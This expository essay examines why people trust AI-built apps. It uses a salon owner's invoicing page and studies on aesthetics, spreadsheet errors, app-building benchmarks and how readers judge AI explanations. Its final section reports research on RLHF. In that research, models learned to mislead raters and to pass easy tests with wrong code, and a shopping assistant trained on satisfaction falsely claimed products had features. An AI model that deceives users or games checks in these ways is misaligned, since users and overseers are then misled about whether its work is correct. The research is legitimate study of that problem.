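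Each rater tried a small task in one application, such as adding a medicine called Lisinopril to a schedule for 9 a.m., and rated how clear the application's purpose was and how easy the task had been. After doing the same with a second application built from the same request, the rater saw the two side by side and said which was more attractive, which had the more suitable style, which was easier to use and which they trusted more. Raters could also answer "no preference."

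Ortiz and colleagues discarded raters who rushed or who failed a test question in which one of two pages did not load. That left 205 people and 1,986 comparisons. Both applications appeared on the screen in 1,071 of these comparisons, and the side-by-side results use only those.

| | Firebase Studio | Bolt | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, rated alone (1 to 5) | 3.92 | 3.95 | 3.96 |
| Ease of use, rated alone (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.81 | 3.85 |
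| Preferred for ease of use | 42.5% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| Preferred for trust | 41.2% | 29.2% | 22.7% |
| Preferred for visual appeal | 45.5% | 36.8% | 28.9% |
| Preferred for suitable style | 45.1% | 33.9% | 28.9% |

When people rated applications one at a time, the platforms were almost indistinguishable. The only statistically reliable difference was that Firebase Studio's applications seemed slightly harder to use than Bolt's. When people compared two applications directly, they favored Firebase Studio's on every measure, although the differences between platforms were small. Ortiz and colleagues conclude that comparison is the only reliable way to rank such systems, because people struggle to judge an application on its own. The salon owner, who has only one preview, has to judge it that way.

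Greater sensitivity doesn't explain everything, though, because it should make a small difference clearer, not reverse it. People rated Firebase Studio's applications as harder to use than Bolt's when they had just used them, but easier when they saw them next to a competing application. A halo effect could explain this, since the side-by-side view shows people both designs as they answer. But the first result may also have been chance, and the two sets of ratings cover different applications, because the side-by-side set leaves out every pair in which one failed to appear.

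The three platforms ranked in the same order on trust and visual appeal, but the study can't show that people trusted the applications because they were attractive. Three platforms can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. The platforms also ranked in the same order on ease of use, so people may have trusted whichever applications worked best for them.

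Some details also fit badly with the idea that trust simply follows looks. The gap in visual appeal was wider between Firebase Studio and Bolt than between Firebase Studio and Replit, but the gap in trust was about the same for both pairs. Judging by the win rates, people had no preference on trust in about 39% of comparisons, against 27% for visual appeal, so some of them evidently thought one application looked better without trusting it more.

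The study also cannot show whether the trust was deserved. Ortiz and colleagues automatically checked whether each application loaded and displayed something, but they did not test whether it stored data correctly or kept one user's records from another. Leaving out the applications that never appeared also removed the most obvious failures before anyone was asked about trust. Raters had 15 minutes for the survey and completed nearly ten comparisons on average, which left about a minute and a half for each pair of applications and all the questions about it. Ortiz and colleagues asked raters which application they trusted more, without specifying what they should trust it to do.

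Quome funded the study and has an interest in this market because it has its own application generator. It also hosted the applications for the test, and all the authors list it as an affiliation. The published ranking leaves out Quome's generator, and the results show no sign that the funding distorted them. But some applications may have failed to appear because they were moved to Quome's servers, not because the platform had built them badly. The platforms have also changed a good deal since September 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to which is best now.

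To find out whether looks cause misplaced trust, researchers would need to vary appearance and hidden defects independently. They could make a polished and a plain version of the same booking application, each with and without a defect. Tuch and colleagues used a similar design with their online shop, but shoppers could notice the defect. This study would need a defect that ordinary use doesn't reveal, such as a flaw that exposes other customers' phone numbers. People should then accept the sound and defective versions equally often, because they can't tell them apart. If they accepted 80% of the polished applications and 60% of the plain ones, polish would lead people to accept an extra 20 of every 100 defective applications.

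### When function comes first

Evidence suggests that people with a job to do care more about function than looks. *DuetUI* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that builds an interface around a task, such as planning a trip, while the user works on it. In interviews, the 24 participants consistently put logical structure and ease of use ahead of beauty. One said, "I didn't even notice the aesthetics". Another thought a beautiful interface might keep them using it a bit longer. Incorrect information did far more damage, and one participant said their trust collapsed completely after seeing some.

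This was a small study of a different question, and people can't always say what has influenced them. A design they didn't notice may still have improved their mood. But the interview findings are consistent with the experiments on the shop, the medical website and the coffee machine. In all three, poor function counted against the product and good looks did not make up for it. A salon owner is therefore unlikely to overlook a calendar that won't open because it looks attractive.

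But she can only react to failures she notices. In Grishin and Gillan's experiment, people clicked a button when they thought they had finished a task, and the software recorded whether they were on the right page. Nobody told them the result. Even on the two more usable versions of the website, they finished on the right page only about half the time, and on the less usable versions, less than half the time. Over the four days, their success rate did not improve, but their ratings of the site's usability went up. They earned only 55 cents a day, so some may have clicked through carelessly. Others probably believed they had found the right test result or booked the appointment, and gave the website credit for it. The salon owner could make the same mistake if she sees "Booking confirmed" and doesn't check that the booking is in the calendar.

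## Judging an application by trying it out

Suppose the salon owner does check the calendar, and the booking is there. Pleased, she asks the platform to add invoices, with instalments for regulars, reminders about unpaid bills and a monthly total. A few minutes later she creates a $60 invoice for a bath and trim, marks it as paid and sees the month's total rise by $60. A $90 invoice in three instalments works too.

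She has learned something from this. The application runs, the new feature exists, the database keeps what she types and the total includes it. Many bad applications fail at one of these points. But hers has three faults that she hasn't come across:

- When a customer pays a $100 bill in three instalments, the application rounds each one to $33.33. One cent remains unpaid after the last instalment, so the customer keeps getting reminders.
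- The owner and her assistant both open the same $60 invoice. The owner adds a $15 nail trim and saves. The assistant's screen still shows $60, so when she adds $20 for removing tangles and saves, her version replaces the owner's. The bill comes to $80 instead of $95.
- The application dates invoices by Coordinated Universal Time, which is four hours ahead of New York in spring. If the owner writes an invoice in New York at nine in the evening on March 31, it gets the date April 1 and counts towards the wrong month.

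She tried the page alone on a quiet afternoon, entering her usual prices, with two invoices in the database. This was a natural way to try it, but it could not have revealed any of the three faults.

### How much a clean run can show

Suppose she now tries 20 invoices and all come out right. If the application fails on a share *f* of invoices, the chance that *n* invoices in a row work is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 14%, the chance that all 20 work is about 5%. A higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such trials, so statisticians say she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 14%.

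Twenty clean tries can't rule out an error rate of 13%, which would mean about eight wrong invoices a week if she sends 60. The true rate may be far lower, or zero.

| Clean tries in a row | Failure rate she can rule out, with 95% confidence | Chance of missing a fault that affects 1 invoice in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% | 77% |
| 20 | above 14% | 36% |
| 60 | above 5% | 5% |
| 300 | above 1% | almost zero |

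Beyond the first row, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives roughly the same limit.

Trying an application is still much better than looking at it. Suppose half of all applications are sound and the other half fail on one invoice in 20. Every sound application would pass her 20 tries, but so would 36% of the defective ones, so 20 passes should raise her confidence that the application is sound from 50% to 74%. In the earlier example, where polish took almost no effort, a polished look raised it only to 51%.

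All these figures assume that her tries are a random sample of the invoices she will later send, which they aren't. If none of the 20 is a $100 bill in three parts, she learns nothing about such bills from them, and she wouldn't from another thousand like them. But the rounding fault happens every time, so one try with the right amount would expose it. She could find the second fault by opening the same invoice in two browser windows. She would learn more from a few awkward cases than from hundreds of ordinary ones, but she has to think of them first, and programmers mostly learn to do that by having missed such faults before. Some security flaws don't show up in any ordinary trial, however many awkward amounts she types.

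Her 20 tries may not even have been of the same version of the application. If she asked for a change after every second invoice, she tried ten versions twice each, and any change can break something that worked before. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) tested how well AI models keep building on their own code. Its benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, has 69 chains of 5 to 15 engineering requests. The model starts each request from the code it has already written, including any mistakes. The best of nine models solved 18.5% of the chains, and 38 chains were not solved by any model. Each request would take hours of work, so these chains are much harder than making the week start on Monday. But they show that mistakes can carry over from one version to the next, and that a successful trial on Tuesday is weak evidence about the version she publishes on Friday.

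### How often AI-built applications pass a scripted trial

A more systematic trial starts with a written list of what the application should do. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists for 100 web applications, including a habit tracker and a tool for approving purchase requests. The lists contain 964 workflows, each a series of steps a user might take, such as creating an account, writing a post, commenting on it and signing out. An AI model gets a description of the application in everyday language and up to five hours to build it. A second AI then uses the result in a browser and records which steps succeed.

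The published scores come from 50 of the 100 applications. In March 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of workflows. By December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 83.52%, according to *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* from Vals AI, the company that runs the benchmark.

The two scores come from the same tasks but were graded differently. In March a workflow passed if at least 90% of its steps succeeded, but since November 23 every step has had to succeed. Vals AI also added a second AI judge to discard failures that were the testing AI's fault, and removed or corrected impossible steps. These last two changes should have raised scores, but when Vals AI regraded the existing applications, all the scores fell. The improvement since March is therefore probably larger than the 22 points between the two scores. The December table doesn't show the exact improvement because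 it leaves out GPT-5.3-Codex.

Older scores can also mislead readers who compare them with the new ones. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), published in October, gives Claude Opus 5.5 89.8%, which looks better than Fable 5.2's score, but the December table gives the same model 78.49%. The stricter rule probably explains part of the drop, but the applications cost different amounts to build, so the scores seem to come from separate runs.

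The salon owner needs an application in which every workflow works. If each workflow has an 83.5% chance of working, and the workflows succeed or fail independently, the chance that ten of them all work is 0.835¹⁰, or about 16.5%. Ten is realistic because the 50 applications average between nine and ten workflows each.

But workflows don't fail independently. If the login is broken, for example, every workflow that begins with logging in fails. Some applications are also much harder to build than others. In the March results, the five best models passed about 56% of workflows on average. If each application had ten independent workflows, about 0.3% of applications would have been perfect and about 0.03% would have failed every workflow. In fact, 8.8% were perfect and 12.8% scored zero. The 17% is therefore probably too low for Fable 5.2. The true share of perfect applications could be as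 high as 83.5%, if every application either worked completely or not at all.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), a benchmark from Replit, directly measures the share of applications that fully work. Nine models built 17 products through 241 successive feature requests, which is closer to how the salon owner works. An AI then carried out 544 test plans, and a build counted as working only if it passed all of its plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds worked fully. If each product's 32 plans had failed independently at a rate of 2%, about 52% of builds would have worked fully, so failures seem to cluster here too.

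Replit uses this benchmark to choose models for its platform, so it has a reason to make the benchmark realistic, but it also has a reason to publish good results. Over three releases of one family of models, first-attempt success on the products that Replit has made public rose from 3% to 53%. A third or more of the best builds still have a fault somewhere, but a maker who tried three features in one of those faulty builds would probably find that all three worked.

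The salon owner can't use these benchmarks to estimate how likely her own application is to work. Vals AI deliberately wrote longer descriptions than people usually type into vibe coding tools, so her short request leaves more for the AI to guess. But she can ask for corrections when something is wrong, while in Vibe Code Bench nobody gives the model any feedback. An invoicing page also belongs to a difficult group, applications that have to send email and take payments. In March, GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 30% of workflows in these applications, compared with 71% in those that used no outside services. The benchmark included only seven applications that needed both email and payments, and newer models may have closed much of that gap.

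Tran and colleagues sorted the failed workflows in applications that had started successfully by what went wrong. A feature was missing in 47% of them. In another 20%, the tester couldn't sign up, log in or get the right kind of account, and in 15% the application blocked something it should have allowed. Wrong data or faulty logic behind the screen accounted for only 2%. A few minutes of clicking would reveal most of these problems, which supports trying an application out.

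But the 2% doesn't show that hidden faults are rare, because the testing AI works under much the same conditions as the salon owner did. It uses one browser at a time, with a new account and little data. Such a test would never include two people editing the same invoice at once, and Tran and colleagues did not look for security flaws.

Even a scripted trial leaves room for judgement. To check the testing AI, pairs of reviewers went through 18 of the applications by hand. Both reviewers in a pair followed the same written steps in the same application and marked each step as a pass or a fail. They disagreed on between 6% and 11% of the steps, depending on the pair. The salon owner has no script to follow and no second reviewer to compare results with.

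### What vibe coders say they check

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, asked 162 vibe coders how they work. They recruited 54 people with no programming background, 54 novices and 54 professionals through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the median answers:

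| Statement, in short | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code looks right but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I usually run it once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I test or review it carefully before I use it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error I ask the AI again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

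Only the last two rows differ reliably between groups. The non-developers were as aware as the professionals that AI-written code can be fragile and misleading, so ignorance of the risk doesn't explain why people accept faulty applications. The groups differed in what they could do about the risk. For example, a professional who doubts an invoice total can open the code and see how it handles the cents, while a non-developer can ask the AI to look again.

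People in all three groups tended to agree both that they run the code once and that they test it carefully. Some may do one and then the other, while others may consider a single run a careful test.

In answer to a separate question, about 45% of professionals said they always check the code before using it, and about 45% of novices said they often do. Non-developers reported checking less often, and they were the only group in which anyone said never.

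The difference between the groups weakened once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how long people had been vibe coding, how many hours a week they did it, and how much they coded without AI. In their regression, a method for separating the influence of several factors, a person's group no longer reliably predicted how often they checked, but how much they coded without AI did. For each step up the scale of weekly hours spent coding without AI, the odds of reporting more frequent checking rose by about 15%, with a margin of error from 1% to 31%.

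This suggests that regular practice at writing code matters more than calling oneself a professional. Professionals and non-developers may still differ. The estimated odds were 40% higher for professionals, but the margin of error ran from 17% lower to 134% higher, so 162 people were too few to tell. A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether coding makes people check more or whether careful people are more likely to take up coding.

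All of this is self-reported, and most of us would rather describe ourselves as careful. The groups also depend on self-description. Fawzy and colleagues could compare 96 people's answers with a screening question from four weeks earlier, and 25 of them had described their experience differently. Some people who don't check may also have good reason not to, because the non-developers mostly used vibe coding for creative and hobby projects, and only 17% used it for production work in their jobs.

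### Spreadsheets, an earlier kind of amateur software

Researchers have spent decades comparing what people believe about their own spreadsheets with what the spreadsheets contain. Spreadsheet formulas are small programs, and most people who write them have never trained as programmers. A wrong total in a spreadsheet looks just like a right one, as it does on the invoicing page.

Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 80 business students to build a two-year income statement for a company that sells slow cookers. All had taken a course on spreadsheets and another that used spreadsheets extensively. The students got the prices, salaries, rent and tax rate in a paragraph of text. Afterwards, they estimated the probability that they had made an error.

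The 35 students who worked alone put the chance that their spreadsheet contained an error at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made errors. On the earlier measure of over-trust, their average confidence was 82% and only 14% of their spreadsheets were correct, a gap of 68 percentage points. Students in groups of three estimated 13%, and the actual figure was 27%, a gap of 14 points. Their gap was smaller mainly because they made fewer errors, not because they were less confident.

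When Panko showed one class the results, the students were amazed. He then asked those who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they were among the few who had got it right, and well over half did.

These were students working for extra credit on a single task, and a spreadsheet with any error counted as incorrect. But experienced developers also make many errors. Panko describes a 1987 study by Brown and Gould in which nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers built three spreadsheets each. Errors appeared in 63% of the 27 spreadsheets, and every developer made at least one. On average, the developers described themselves as "quite confident". *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) describes an experiment by Panko and Sprague in which business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience had about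 the same error rate as those with little or none.

People make few mistakes per formula, but a spreadsheet has many formulas. Panko reports that experimenters have found uncorrected errors in at least 1% of formula cells. If a spreadsheet had 100 formulas, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, it would have a 63% chance of containing at least one error. As with the workflows, this is only an approximation, because errors aren't independent when people copy a wrong formula into other cells.

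Audits of spreadsheets that companies use have also found many errors. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) lists seven audits that together found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets, while the most recent ones, which generally used better methods, found them in at least 86%. Most of the older auditors used techniques that were unlikely to catch the majority of errors. If people whose job was to find errors missed that many, a spreadsheet's owner who glances at the total is unlikely to do better.

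Most of these errors were probably not disastrous. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that 94% of audited spreadsheets had errors, but two experienced auditors told Panko that only about 5% of spreadsheets had what one of them called "show stopper" errors. However, *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) cites a review of earlier research which found that nobody could yet estimate accurately how common errors were or how much harm they did, because auditors disagreed about what counts as an error and looked for them in different ways.

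The percentages therefore don't apply to AI-built applications. Besides, the students wrote every formula themselves, while the salon owner wrote none of her code. The pattern of high confidence after a result that looks right probably does apply, because she gets no more warning of a hidden error than they did.

Panko's explanation is mostly about feedback. Research shows that experts judge their own accuracy well if they regularly and systematically find out when they were wrong. Expert bridge players, who analyse every hand, are well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see just as many cards but have no need to analyse the results, and they are no better calibrated at blackjack than anyone else. The salon owner is in a similar position to the dealers. If the application undercharges a customer by $15, the customer may not notice or mention it, and the owner goes on believing that her invoices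 are right.

Skipping checks is also rewarding, because the user finishes sooner, avoids a dull task, and usually sees nothing bad happen right away. In a second experiment, Panko tried to reduce overconfidence by telling students in advance what percentage of earlier students had got the task wrong. He calls the result modestly successful.

### Enjoyment, effort and pride

Every maker needs some rule for when to stop testing. A sensible rule would depend on how much the tests had covered and how much harm a fault could do. Makers may also stop because they feel good about the application. That feeling has several proposed explanations, some with much more evidence than others.

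The best evidence concerns the confidence people gain from fixing mistakes. Panko describes a study of experienced ships' officers in a simulator, who repeatedly came dangerously close to other vessels and became more confident in their skill because they avoided a collision. He suggests that people who catch errors while building a spreadsheet gain confidence in the same way. Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) adds that people are proud of the errors they fix and have no idea how many remain.

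If the salon owner finds that the reminder email has the wrong phone number and the AI corrects it, the application has one fault fewer. Finding the mistake also gives her a reason to look for more. Yet she may well feel that the application has now been properly tested. The simulator study supports the general idea, but it involved ships, and nobody has shown the same effect with vibe coding.

Enjoyment is a more speculative cause. Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, compares vibe coding to playing a slot machine. On some machines, a player can bet 20 cents, win back 15 and hear a celebration despite losing 5 cents. Gambling researchers call this a loss disguised as a win and have found that players' bodies react to it much as they do to a real win. Thomas argues that a burst of new code can have the same effect on a programmer even if the code is no good.

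The research on slot machines is experimental, but its extension to vibe coding is an analogy. Thomas supports it with the experience of Armin Ronacher, a well-known programmer who spent two months building tools with AI. He felt great about quite a few of them, then found that he didn't use them or that they didn't work as he had expected. She also cites METR's first trial, but that measured programmers' speed, not their enjoyment. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, all three groups tended to agree that vibe coding is fun and creatively satisfying, but the survey didn't test whether those who enjoyed it more checked less. Someone who enjoys playing with an application might try more things and find more faults.

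Experiments with furniture give some support to effort and authorship as explanations. In the 2012 paper "The IKEA Effect", Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely found that people who had assembled a plain storage box offered more money for it than people who saw the same box already assembled. The effect faded when people didn't get to finish assembling. The salon owner's invoicing page may likewise seem more valuable to her because she spent three evenings on it. But she could value it more without believing it has no faults, and she may feel less like its author than someone who assembled a box, because the AI built it. Those three evenings also gave her more chances to notice problems.

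The spreadsheet experiment comes a little closer to showing pride of authorship. Students working alone thought they were less likely to have made errors than other students working alone. They hadn't seen the other spreadsheets, so this may have reflected people's usual tendency to think they are better than average, rather than any effect of having made the spreadsheet.

The salon owner also has a simpler, practical reason to stop looking for faults. If she finds another, she has to describe it, pay for another attempt and try everything again before she can treat the page as finished.

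## Judging an application by what the AI says about it

When the AI finishes the invoicing page, it posts a summary in the chat. Suppose it tells the salon owner that she can now split any bill into equal instalments, that the application rounds each one to the nearest cent, and that customers will get reminders until they have paid in full. All of this is true, and if she thought it through, she could discover the rounding fault that leaves a $100 bill one cent short. But she reads the summary, recognises what she asked for and moves on.

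The owner can't compare the summary with the code, as a programmer could, so she has to assume that the two match. She also has to notice when an accurate summary describes a mistake.

### Looking for mistakes in an accurate description

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether people can judge AI-generated code by the AI's explanation of it, under favourable conditions. The ten participants worked in marketing and sales and used marketing data in their jobs, but had never worked as programmers or data scientists. Each reviewed eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales at an imaginary television company. For each analysis, the AI model Llama-3.1-70B had written and run code, then explained its methods and results in ordinary language. The participants saw the explanations but never the code. Virk and Liu had checked the explanations by hand and edited them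 where necessary, so that they were accurate and a layperson could follow them.

Participants had good reason to be suspicious, because a highlighted note on each task told them that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. They had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing any shortcomings. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

The group didn't reliably catch any of the flaws, and all ten people overlooked some that could have led to a bad business decision. One task was to work out how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. In another task, the AI looked for the mix of advertising and other factors that would maximise sales, but considered only levels within the company's past range. Nobody objected, though spending more on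 advertising than ever before is an obvious thing to try. Most of these marketing and sales people also failed to notice that the AI had explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays.

Technical language can't be the whole explanation, because almost three-quarters of the flaws participants found involved technical content. They were better at objecting to something in the text than at noticing what the AI had left out. The salon owner's summary probably won't mention what happens when two people edit the same invoice, and the owner may not notice the omission.

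Some of the objections were also wrong. A real estate manager thought the AI should have used more data to test its forecasts than to build them, which is the reverse of normal practice. If the salon owner had a similar misunderstanding, she might ask the AI to change something that worked.

Virk and Liu then surveyed 18 more people with the same kind of background. This time the explanations listed the AI's decisions as separate steps instead of describing them in paragraphs. For half of the tasks, participants also saw two alternatives to each step, such as a different statistical method. When shown only the steps, eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with four of nine when shown the alternatives too.

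The groups were so small that, even if clear steps made no difference, a gap as wide as five of ten versus eight of nine would appear by chance about one time in seven. This was also the only one of many flaws that clear steps made substantially easier to find. The alternatives had mixed effects. On four of the eight tasks, the people who saw them found the most flaws by a wide margin, though those flaws had little to do with the alternatives. Virk and Liu suspect that technical alternatives can overwhelm people but can also prompt them to think harder.

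Current models would avoid many of the mistakes that Llama-3.1-70B made in 2024, but readers would be no better at finding the mistakes that remained. The surveys had no group that went without the warnings and no group of data scientists, so we can't tell how much the warnings helped or how much better data scientists would have done.

### Easy reading, length and confident wording

A reader who can't check a claim may judge it by how easy it is to read. In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read.

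AI models rarely write anything hard to read. To study how this affects programmers, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues checked 517 answers that an early version of ChatGPT had given to programming questions, and found incorrect information in 52% of them (*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, 2023). They also showed 12 programmers, mostly students, pairs of answers to the same question, one by ChatGPT and one by a person. The programmers could run the code and look things up, but they still failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of them attributed this to ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and its thorough, readable solutions.

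The study's error rate is now out of date. When the programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer, that answer was wrong 77% of the time. This figure is easy to misread, because ChatGPT had got five of the experiment's eight questions wrong. Anyone who picked its answers without reading them would have been wrong about 63% of the time. With only 56 pairs of ratings, the difference could easily be chance. Overall, the programmers preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct. Good writing sometimes misled them, but they could still often tell which answer was better.

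Readers can reach a very different verdict if they judge answers on something other than correctness. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 130 programming questions with the accepted or most popular human ones. The researchers did the judging themselves and preferred ChatGPT's answers for 97 questions, mainly based on how readable, comprehensive and informative the answers were. The salon owner can judge those qualities as well as anyone, but a wrong answer can have all of them.

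Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured the effects of length and confident wording separately. In their first set of experiments, 122 people read an AI's answers and explanations for general-knowledge and exam questions, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, a probability they could calculate from its output but users don't normally see.

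When a correct answer and an incorrect one were picked at random, people had rated the correct one higher about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The model's internal confidence was higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time. The model's calculations therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it to people.

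In the second set, 179 other people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure the AI sounded. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By the same measure, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference too small to mean much.

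A long explanation can be a reasonable sign that a person knows the subject. A builder who can talk for ten minutes about damp has probably seen a lot of it. But an AI can write 300 words about the invoicing page as easily as 30, so length, like polish, has lost some of its value as evidence.

The AI's wording also strongly affected people's estimates. "I am sure" raised them and "I am not sure" lowered them, which is sensible if the wording matches the model's internal confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where it did, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Designers could build that matching into an interface, since people can evidently use a warning that appears only when the AI is unsure.

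These effects may differ in size with today's coding tools. Steyvers and colleagues used older models and deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, which left people more room to be overconfident than they would have with a better model. Trivia answers are also simply right or wrong, unlike an invoicing page, which can get almost everything right and still contain an error.

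Reading more slowly may not help much either. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an experiment in which people checked factual claims using AI explanations, retrieved documents or both. Explanations helped, except when they were convincingly wrong. The time people spent was barely correlated with their accuracy (0.099). When people with such help judged a claim wrongly, their confidence still averaged more than 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

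### Knowing that an AI wrote it

The salon owner knows that an AI wrote her summary, and this might make her more careful. In many experiments, people thought less of a text once they learned that an AI wrote it. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, people rated identical texts far more highly when they were labelled "Human" than when they were labelled "AI". In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, people and organisations were trusted less when they disclosed that they had used AI.

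Akpinar and colleagues' own experiment seemed to show the opposite. They gave 69 readers with a background in machine learning the abstracts of research papers. Each abstract came in three versions: the researchers' original, the original edited by a small AI model, and one the model had written from the full paper. About half the readers knew which version they were reading, and the others had to guess.

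The guesses were right 35 times out of 98, hardly better than the one in three expected from chance. Readers thought that people had written 20 of the 33 abstracts that were entirely the AI's work. They also rated how far they trusted what they read, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Version of the abstract | Average trust when readers knew the source | Average trust when they had to guess |
|---|---|---|
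| Written by people | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Written by AI | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The two averages differ clearly only in the two rows where readers learned that a person had written at least the original. They are almost the same for abstracts that the AI had written entirely, although Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness about the use of AI was what raised trust, even for those abstracts. When readers saw all three versions side by side, 55% of those who knew the sources chose the edited one, while those who had to guess showed no reliable preference.

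This doesn't really contradict the earlier experiments, because they mostly compared an AI label with a human label or with no label. Akpinar and colleagues instead compared readers who knew the source with readers who had just tried to work out whether an AI was involved. Many of the second group looked for clumsy phrases and other clues, which may have made them warier of everything they read.

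None of this shows whether labels help people judge applications more accurately. If a label made the salon owner trust every summary a little less, she would reject more defective applications but also more sound ones. A label that appears on every message doesn't help her decide which ones to doubt. The warnings in Virk and Liu's survey had the same limitation because they appeared on every task.

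### Training an AI on people's approval

An AI may write persuasively partly because of how it was trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers. Developers use these judgments to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict what people will approve of. They then train the AI to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If a wrong answer looks right to the raters, it scores as well as a right one.

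Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a model answers 60% of questions correctly. Raters will approve 70% of its answers. If the model learned to argue so well that raters approved 70% of its wrong answers, its approval rate would rise to 82% with no change in accuracy. To reach 82% through accuracy alone, it would have to answer 84% of questions correctly. If persuasion is easier to learn than accuracy, training on raters' approval will favour persuasion.

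*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training rewards confident assertion over accurate hedging because raters tend to mark down answers that admit uncertainty. The paper bases this on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment.

To measure the effect, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on two kinds of task. They asked people to judge output from before and after training, without telling them which was which. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage, and were also given the model's argument for its answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

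For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on ratings of similar answers and the other on general ratings of chatbots. They had too few ratings for programming, so they instead rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly judged programs by running two or three simple tests.

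Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table shows how often people accepted wrong output on the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong output accepted before training | Wrong output accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
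| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming result closely resembles the salon owner's trial run. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards some passed all three to five of a student's tests. The wrong programs were also harder to read, so students relied even more on testing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

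In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for the experiments behind these figures and found what they call major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit, and may explain much of the result. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, but the table can't show how strongly ordinary training has this effect.

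*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the incentive can change a model's behaviour. The researchers studied an AI shopping assistant whose customers wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with a certain resolution. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't settle the question. The researchers compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

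After training, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature in 67.9% of cases where its information showed the opposite, up from 11.8% before. Where it had no information either way, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. These two situations and a third, where the information showed that the product had the feature, were equally common in the experiment, so the share of claims that the information supported can be calculated. It fell from 73% before training to only 39% after, not much better than the 33% a customer could expect without asking.

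Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model internally represented as true. Training had mainly made its statements less consistent with that internal representation, rather than making it worse at working out the facts. This differs from an honest mistake, and asking the assistant for a fuller explanation wouldn't necessarily fix it.

The experiment shows what can happen when developers reward satisfaction and little else. It used a small model, and another AI classified the assistant's claims. Commercial developers also reward other things, including code that passes tests, so we can't infer much from these percentages about how often Lovable's AI misdescribes an application.

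Approval may be an unreliable basis for training even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people which of two texts they preferred and then secretly swapped some of their choices. People didn't notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also found that training a reward model on data with many wrong preferences hardly changed the result of the usual accuracy check. These findings suggest that a preference can be much less settled than it looks in the training data, so developers can't count on raters to notice when something has gone wrong. They don't show that people prefer confident answers to correct ones.

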